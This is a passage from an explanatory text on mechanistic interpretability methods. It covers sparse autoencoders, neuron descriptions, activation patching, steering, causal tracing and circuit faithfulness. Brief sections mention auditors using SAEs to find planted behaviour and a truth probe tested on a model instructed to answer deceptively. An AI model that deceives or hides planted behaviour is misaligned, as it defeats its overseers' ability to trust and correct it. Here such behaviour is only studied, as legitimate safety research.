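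Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusion about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with every item understandable and none missing, might not give better detectors than an ordinary probe. He saw the experiment as a test of whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This hypothesis might be false however good the dictionary is, in which case the result counts against interpretability more broadly. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only one reason for the change. SAEs had also failed on several other practical tasks and had known faults, such as missing features. He would have accepted an SAE that was slightly worse than a probe, but the large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

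Another commenter suggested that the SAE may have found one of the model's own concepts, which overlaps with harmful intent, perhaps with a correlation of 0.98, but doesn't match the labels people gave to the prompts. A probe trained on those labels would then score higher even if the SAE described the model better. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE items predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, which would be a better test of whether the items are the model's own concepts. The DeepMind result strongly supports using a probe to detect a known property when labels are available, but it is weaker evidence about which concepts the model uses.

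People still use SAEs to explore. The DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks thought that most of their good applications were in discovery and in suggesting hypotheses. Another participant compared them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that may not be real. Auditors use SAEs this way to look for planted behaviour. SAEs may also help to steer models, but published results conflict on whether they beat simple methods. Potts's song *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) is about this disagreement.

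Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has the data to isolate a known problem. He and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed its use of gender by picking out the relevant SAE items by hand, with no labelled examples of gender. Someone later got good results by deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but deleting words only works when the problem shows up in particular words.

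### The case for neurons

An SAE may add structure of its own, so it makes sense to check whether the original neurons are as poor a basis for describing the network as people thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. It uses this finding to build a method that traces circuits directly through neurons.

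Cammarata's essay, published that October, goes further and tries to explain why neurons had looked so hard to interpret. He blames network designs that made the deeper layers learn poorly, and tools that made the result look worse than it was. His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he added later design improvements and kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks will put unrelated things together.

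He also re-examined the example from *Zoom In* in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read that combination back out, but he found none that did.

Cammarata's evidence about language models is less controlled. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. In his audit of Qwen3-32B, he classed 90% of neurons as having one main job and roughly another 7% as having two related jobs. This looks like a huge improvement, but the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" all changed between 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell from these figures how much each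 change contributed. Running the new tools on the 2023 models would help separate their effects.

The standard matters because Cammarata counts many odd-looking combinations as related. He describes neurons that grow like branches during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last unrelated. But an imaginative person can connect almost any two things in a few steps, so a plausible chain isn't enough. The order in which the neuron acquires its responses during training is better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

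### Goodfire's tests

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more systematic study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero for every token raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. This is promising for short explanations, but Bushnaq's warning about SAEs applies here too, because a small rise in average error can hide a larger loss of ability on particular tasks.

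For each neuron, they next traced which earlier parts of the circuit drove its activation and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Counting modes is a better way to tell how many functions a neuron has than judging whether its inputs look alike, because inputs that seem unrelated may lead to the same computation.

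AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in four ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification.** This test concerns whether the descriptions can tell a neuron's modes apart, which matters for the minority of neurons with several.
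- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the description. Using the predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron caused, measured against the most that any repair could achieve. The figure covers strong activations only.
- **Input synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

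Simulation is probably the most informative of these for a mechanistic explanation, because the description must correctly predict the activations that matter to the model. Input synthesis is impressive because it tests a prediction about text nobody has seen, but it shows only that the description covers one thing that activates the neuron, and there could be others.

The study also includes random directions as a baseline. A random direction mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so it shouldn't be a meaningful unit. If random directions were as easy to describe as neurons, good descriptions would reflect the describer's skill more than the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a case of this, a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations. Tigges and colleagues conclude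 from their results that neurons are meaningful units, though they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support this conclusion in a different way, by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", so it looks polysemantic only when its output is ignored. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

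Neurons do less well in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image classifier AlexNet, principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did. This is consistent with Cammarata's view that neurons do worse there because of the older designs, but it means that each new design needs its own check.

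### Describing a neuron and explaining a behaviour

*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises the reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside a leading model. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

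The Goodfire study came out three weeks later and answers part of Potts's first objection, since it tests descriptions on new text. It does much less to answer Hilton. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because one is about how much of a model people understand and the other is about how many neurons have a main function.

To explain the counting network's behaviour, we need to know how it combines its neurons as well as when each one is active. Its first neuron is active when at least one switch is on, and its second is active when both are on. Suppose another network has the same two neurons, so the same descriptions are correct for it, but it computes "different" as h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ − 2h₂. Its score is 1 whenever at least one switch is on, so it gives a different answer from the counting network when both are on.

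Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but an explanation of what they do with one token still has to cover more neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that the Goodfire test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in each layer and did not prune a further expert that is always on. In a model with 40 such layers, that is 12,800 neurons for one token, not counting the always-on expert. The same post reports measurements on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold.

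Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them, but no single neuron held the fact.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, researchers can interpret many neurons directly but still need another method for the residual stream, which carries information between them.

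For a recent language model, it therefore makes sense to try neurons first. They are already part of the model, so they don't have to be found, and there is no risk that they are artifacts of a second network. If it is unclear which neurons are involved, or the question is about the residual stream, researchers can use an SAE to find candidates. A probe is still better for detecting a known property when labelled examples are available. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. DeepMind had much the same result with SAEs.

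### Scoring a description on new inputs

An investigator needs to test the description of whichever part they choose. The texts that activate the part most strongly help in writing the description, but they can't test it, because the description was written to fit them. They also don't show when the part is inactive. The investigator should set some other texts aside at the start and decide how strong an activation must be to count. A judge, either a person or a model, then reads the description and the texts that were set aside, without seeing the activations, and predicts which of those texts will activate the part.

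Suppose the description is "the customer is angry", and the test uses 10,000 new messages to the furniture shop. The part is active on 200 of them. The judge predicts that it is active on 250, and is right about 150 of those.

| | Part active | Part silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts active | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Judge predicts silent | 50 | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

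Precision, the share of predicted activations that happen, is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Recall, the share of real activations that the judge predicted, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. With samples of this size, both are uncertain by about 6 percentage points. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 98.5%, but it is a poor measure here because the description "never active" would have an accuracy of 98% and a recall of zero.

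The mix of texts can greatly change the precision measured for the same description. If the test had used the 200 active messages and only 200 of the silent ones, the judge would have made about 2 false predictions instead of 100, and precision would have been 99%.

This makes Goodfire's 95% hard to interpret on its own. A neuron might fire in 1% of passages but be tested on equal numbers of firing and silent ones. If the judge is right about 95% of each kind, then in 10,000 ordinary passages it will correctly predict firing in 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly predict it in 495 others, a precision of 16%. If it is right about 90.5% of firing passages and 99.5% of silent ones, its test accuracy is still 95%, but its precision on ordinary text is about 65%. A report should therefore give precision and recall at the part's normal rate of activity. If the part is rarely active,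 the judge can read a random sample of the silent texts, and the investigator can scale up the number of false predictions to estimate the total.

Precision and recall also depend on the cut-off for counting a part as active. Suppose a lower cut-off makes the part active on 600 messages, including 200 of the 250 that the judge picked. Precision rises to 80%, but recall falls to 33%. Cammarata's estimates shift for a similar reason, since a neuron's weak activations tend to include related topics. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

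Random texts on which the part is inactive are usually easy to classify, because most have nothing to do with the description. The test should also include near misses, chosen to distinguish the description from its closest alternatives. For example, angry customers often write in capital letters, so the part might be detecting capitals rather than anger. To check, the investigator could collect 50 calm messages in capitals and 50 angry ones in ordinary type. If the part is active on 45 of the calm messages and 5 of the angry ones, the anger description has 10% precision and 10% recall on this set, while "the message is in capitals" has 90% for both. The first test did not reveal this because anger and capitals mostly occurred together.

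Testing recall requires a separate search for difficult cases. The SAE's "late" item from earlier activates only on late messages, so it would look perfect to an investigator who checked only the messages that activate it. To find that it doesn't activate on angry late messages, the investigator has to collect late messages of every kind and check which ones fail to activate it.

Finally, the same procedure should produce and score descriptions for some random directions. If those descriptions reach 55% precision and 70% recall on the directions' own activations, a neuron whose description reaches 60% and 75% is hardly easier to describe than a random direction, and there is little reason to build an explanation around it.

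## Testing whether a part causes the behaviour

A researcher can correctly describe a part and predict when it will be active even if the network never uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of square patches. They trained it to count up to ten black shapes until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy from a single patch containing a shape. But when they replaced that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In those layers, the answer depended on a separate token that collects information about the whole image.

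In the middle layers, by contrast, probes read the count from those patches much less accurately, but replacing a patch's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same shape in both images. A researcher who relied on probes would have looked in the wrong layers.

Language models show a milder version of this. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They listed the 100 SAE features that best matched the probe's direction and the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 features were on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and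 removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. So the probe's features affected the answers, but the probe was a poor guide to which features mattered most.

### Setting up the experiment

To find out whether the network uses a part, we have to change it and see what happens to the output. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The two inputs should differ in only one respect, because the experiment can only find parts that respond to the difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds parts that deal with the landmark, while pairing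 it with its Italian translation finds parts that deal with the language.

Suppose the refund model approves "My sofa arrived 10 days ago and I want a refund" but refuses the same message with "40 days". These messages make a good pair because only the number of days differs. If the second one were also angrier, we couldn't tell whether a part was responding to the number of days or the anger.

Next we need a measure of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the difference between two logits, here "approved" minus "refused". Many parts of a transformer add to the logits, so a part that adds 2 to the difference counts the same whatever the other parts add. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting difference. If these are the only two answers, raising the difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of "approved" from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 7 increases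 it only from 99.3% to 99.9%. However, a patch that simply damages the model can also raise the logit difference by making the model less sure of "refused", so it's worth checking both logits separately.

The experiment then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the 10-day message and we record its activations. The logit difference is 3.0.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads the 40-day message. The difference is −1.0.
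3. In the patched run, it reads the 40-day message again, but we replace one part's activation with the one from the clean run. The difference is 2.0.

The normalised patching effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4 = 0.75

The patch restored 75% of the difference between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean score completely. The effect can also be negative or greater than 1. In this example, the model starts to approve the late request once the effect passes 0.25, because the logit difference crosses zero there.

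*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the ratio only makes sense if the denominator is positive and not too small. If the clean score were 0.3 and the corrupted score 0.2, a patch that gave 0.5 would have an effect of 3, although it had raised the score by only 0.3. The effects of different parts also don't have to add up to 1. For example, two parts that carry the same information could each have an effect of 0.75.

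### Choosing what replaces an activation

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its output with another number. This can be zero, the part's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input (resampling). The choice can change the result considerably, as we can see in the first neuron of the counting network. Its normal values on the four switch settings are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

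| Replacement for the first neuron | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Zero | 50% |
| Its average, 1 | 75% |
| Its value on a randomly chosen setting | 69% |

Zero has no special meaning for most parts. If a neuron's value is always between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never normally receive. An average is usually closer to normal, and resampling always uses a value that the part does produce. But resampling can still combine values that never occur together. In the counting network, it can set the first neuron to 0 while the second is 1, which no switch setting does. Resampling between two inputs that differ in only one respect makes such combinations less likely.

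### Patching in and knocking out

We patched a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. We could also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that one result doesn't imply the other. Suppose two attention heads in the refund model use the delivery date to detect whether a request is on time. The model might approve the request only if both heads signal that it is on time, or it might need a signal from just one.

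| Experiment on one head | Model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patch its clean activation into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores approval |
| Patch its corrupted activation into the clean run | Stops approval | No effect |

If we ran only one of these experiments, we could conclude that neither head matters. Running both also gives a clue about how the heads work together.

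Patching in also doesn't show where the model computed the information, because a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the earlier steps. If the patch restores approval, the information passed through that part, but the part may not have computed any of it. For example, patching the final residual stream at the last token always restores the clean answer, so that result is not evidence about how the model reads dates.

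### Following a single path

When we patch a part, the change spreads to everything that uses its output. Suppose head A reads the date, neuron B receives A's output, and knocking out either one makes approval less likely. Ordinary patching can't always show whether A affects the decision only through B, or affects it directly while B merely strengthens the signal.

Path patching changes what one part receives from another and leaves the other connections alone. To test the path from A to B, we first compute the activation B would have if it received A's output from the 40-day message and everything else from the 10-day message. We then run the model on the 10-day message and change only B's activation to this value. Suppose the logit difference falls by 3 when we knock out A entirely, but by 1 when we change only the path through B. Then A must also influence the decision by other routes.

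*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found routes like this in four language models. It studied facts that change over time, such as who holds an office in a given year. Information about the year reached the position where the model gives its answer by two routes, one direct and one through the last token of the subject's name. For most questions, the models used both routes, and their contributions added up.

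### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from whatever the direction represents. Researchers can also multiply a feature's existing activation, for example by −1. Multiplying has no effect on inputs where the feature is inactive.

If the strength α is too small, steering may not change the answer even along a direction the model uses, and if it is too large, steering along almost any direction will change it. A researcher should therefore try several strengths, including ones within the feature's normal range, and compare the results with those of random directions of the same length. Suppose steering the refund model towards anger raises its approval rate for late requests from 2% to 30%. Anger probably matters if random directions raise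 the rate only to 3%, but the result is almost no evidence about anger if they raise it to 28%.

The researcher also has to check that the model still works after an intervention. Tiwari and colleagues counted an effect only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. They also checked that their main intervention removed only a small part of the activations, on average 5.7% of their length. But a model that answered "False" to every question would pass the first check, and in one of their tests, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". The features influenced the answer, but removing them didn't make the model more truthful.

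Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show how hard it can be to predict which features will steer a model. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to represent green were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The later features they connect to explain the difference. The first connects to features for naming colours, and the second mainly to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. As these connections suggest, suppressing the second did change the answer when the researchers asked for green's code.

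They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer the model. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, 0.381 when it also saw the later connections, and 0.355 when it saw the words each feature promotes as well. These are preliminary results from ten groups, but a score so close to guessing is a good reason not to infer a feature's effect from its description.

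### How these tests go wrong

An intervention can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a likely example in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences like "Mary and John had lunch, and John passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. One early attention head helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. The researchers corrupted the input either by replacing one name with the other or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the name. With noise, but not with replacement, the head appeared to make the model worse on some measures. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, so the experiment was no longer measuring its normal function. If a result depends on the kind of corruption, an abnormal state like this is one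 of the first explanations to check.

Other parts can also compensate for an ablated one. The same task relies on heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one, backup heads that normally do little start copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.6.

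Compensation shows up as a mismatch between what a part contributes to the output and what we lose by removing it. We can confirm it by ablating the head again while holding all later parts at their clean values. If the logit difference now falls by 2, later parts were compensating. Compensation varies between inputs, so an average can hide it.

Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain area disrupts a finch's song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same area the song recovers. Suddenly silencing the area seems to disturb other areas that could function without it. Similarly, a network may fail after an ablation because later parts receive a signal they can't process properly.

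### The subspace patching illusion

Instead of replacing a part's whole activation, we can patch only along one direction v and leave everything else unchanged:

patched activation = b + (a · v − b · v) v

Here b is the activation on the current input, a is the activation on the other input, and v has length 1. Patching along v is useful when a feature is a direction rather than a neuron. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

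The simplest example is a network with three neurons that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is the third value plus twice the second. The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the number to the output.

Now we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which ignores the third neuron. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The difference along this direction came from the first neuron, but the patch also activated the second neuron, which is normally inactive but can change the output.

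Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to change which name the model preferred. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. They then removed the component of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero. Removing it shouldn't matter if the direction is genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

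Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects genuine directions. They applied it to the third neuron in the small example and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they didn't rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the third neuron and the illusory direction both give 5, so the test can't distinguish them here. The network has only one output, so its outgoing weights respond to only one direction, and the test reduces every candidate to that direction. We can use the example to see how the illusion works, but not to judge whether the test is reliable in a larger model.

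Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts often contribute to the same behaviour, so a part matters if intervening on it removes almost half of the preference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Training like that may only find a direction that produces one particular answer.

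They also dispute the word "illusion", arguing that the patch shows something true about how the network can behave. That is reasonable, but someone who wants to know how the network normally gets its answer still needs to rule out a path that only the patch activates. Patching the whole layer is a simple check. If that has no effect while patching one direction within the layer has a large effect, the claim that the network normally uses that direction needs more evidence, including tests on pairs that weren't used to find it.

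### Where language models keep facts

The best-known use of these methods is an attempt to find where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one activation at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

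Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP layers recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP layers at their corrupted values and restored earlier activations, those activations lost most of their effect, so most of that effect had come through the MLP layers. They hypothesised that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

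To test this, they built an editing method called ROME. It treats the outgoing weights of one MLP layer as a lookup table, in which the activations for "Space Needle" retrieve facts about the Space Needle. ROME changes the table so the same activations retrieve "Paris", while disturbing other entries as little as possible. It produced the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test, which seemed to confirm they had found the right place.

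Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits worked better where tracing had located the fact. For each of 652 facts that another model, GPT-J, already completed correctly, they compared the normalised tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit in that layer. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

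ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The same result makes a successful edit weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Later layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues also show that an edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it too can work through a path that is normally inactive.

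Hase and colleagues credit tracing with identifying, on average, a good token to edit, the last one in the subject's name. But it didn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact. Tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, which is a different question from where an edit will be most effective.

Later work has made the location look less precise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared; with noise, it was two to five times as high. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings of the question it used.

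The broader pattern has held up better. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two ordinary language models and two that fill in missing words in any order. In all four, they found the same site in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name. They used noise, so Zhang and Nanda's concern applies here too, but knocking out MLP layers gave a similar result. The best layers for editing overlapped with this site but didn't match it exactly, so they chose which layers to edit by trying out edits.

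Causal tracing may also find the wrong step. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from later parts that extract it for the answer. It found that edits guided by tracing changed more of the extraction parts, and argues that this makes the edits less robust. A model edited this way might give the new answer to one question but still use the old fact to answer others.

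Nobody knows where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training, so researchers can only compare the results of different methods for locating it. *LACUNA* (2026) chooses which parameters will store certain information before the model learns it. Researchers can then check a method's results against the known location, at least in models built this way.

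## Testing the whole explanation

Patching and ablation can show that a part matters, but a list of correct findings about parts may still be a poor explanation of the behaviour. Suppose we find five attention heads in the refund model that read the delivery date, and patching each one changes the decision. If we keep those five and ablate all the others, the model might approve every request, because a head we never tested normally pushes it towards refusing. Or we might have found every head that matters but be wrong about how later layers combine their outputs. To catch such mistakes, we have to test all the explanation's claims together.

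### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 Small and then test the explanation as a whole. They used the two-name task on which Zhang and Nanda later tested activation patching. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops at "John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

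The explanation has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. The researchers used path patching to find the attention heads responsible, working backwards from the heads that affect the logits directly to the heads that affect those. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
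| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Use the previous token heads' record to signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
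| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Some of these descriptions have more support than others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers checked the duplicate token and induction heads less thoroughly and listed the experiments they had no time to run.

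### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, they ablated every attention head outside it and measured how well the model still did the task. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with a set of heads K ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, so

|F(M) − F(C)|

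should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is why people often say that the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

A circuit can be faithful even though half of the mechanism is missing. Suppose heads A and B do the same job, either is enough for a logit difference of 3, and our circuit contains only A. The model and the circuit both score 3. If we ablate A in both, the model still scores 3 because it has B, but the circuit scores 0. A complete circuit should keep behaving like the model whichever of its heads we remove, so

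|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary heads. Removing one head at a time isn't enough to check this, because if the circuit contains both A and B, removing either one changes nothing. We have to remove B first and then see whether removing A matters. In general, for every head v there should be some set K of other heads for which

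|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In the IOI circuit, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

The circuit did worst on completeness. There are too many possible sets of heads to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets they built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes gave small gaps. The sets built one head at a time gave gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's preference for the right name. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain their effect.

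They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation. The easier completeness tests, which used random sets and whole classes, clearly showed that it was incomplete, which favors the full circuit. Both circuits failed the hardest test, in which deliberately chosen sets produced similarly large gaps.

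The circuit also doesn't cover the MLP layers, which stayed active in all of these tests. Ablating every MLP layer after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so the 87% score depends heavily on MLP computation that the circuit doesn't explain, as well as on the 26 heads.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, and the model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

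Other published circuits have gaps or surplus parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from the literature and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference.

### Why the 87% depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the faithfulness of the same IOI circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, but only at the positions where the circuit doesn't use that head. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from single sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated the other heads at every position.

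The score rose when they ablated connections between parts instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so ablating connections at the specified positions most closely matches their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Such an explanation has probably left out something that normally weakens the model's preference for the right name.

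The way researchers average the results matters too. Suppose we test a circuit on two sentences.

| | Whole model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

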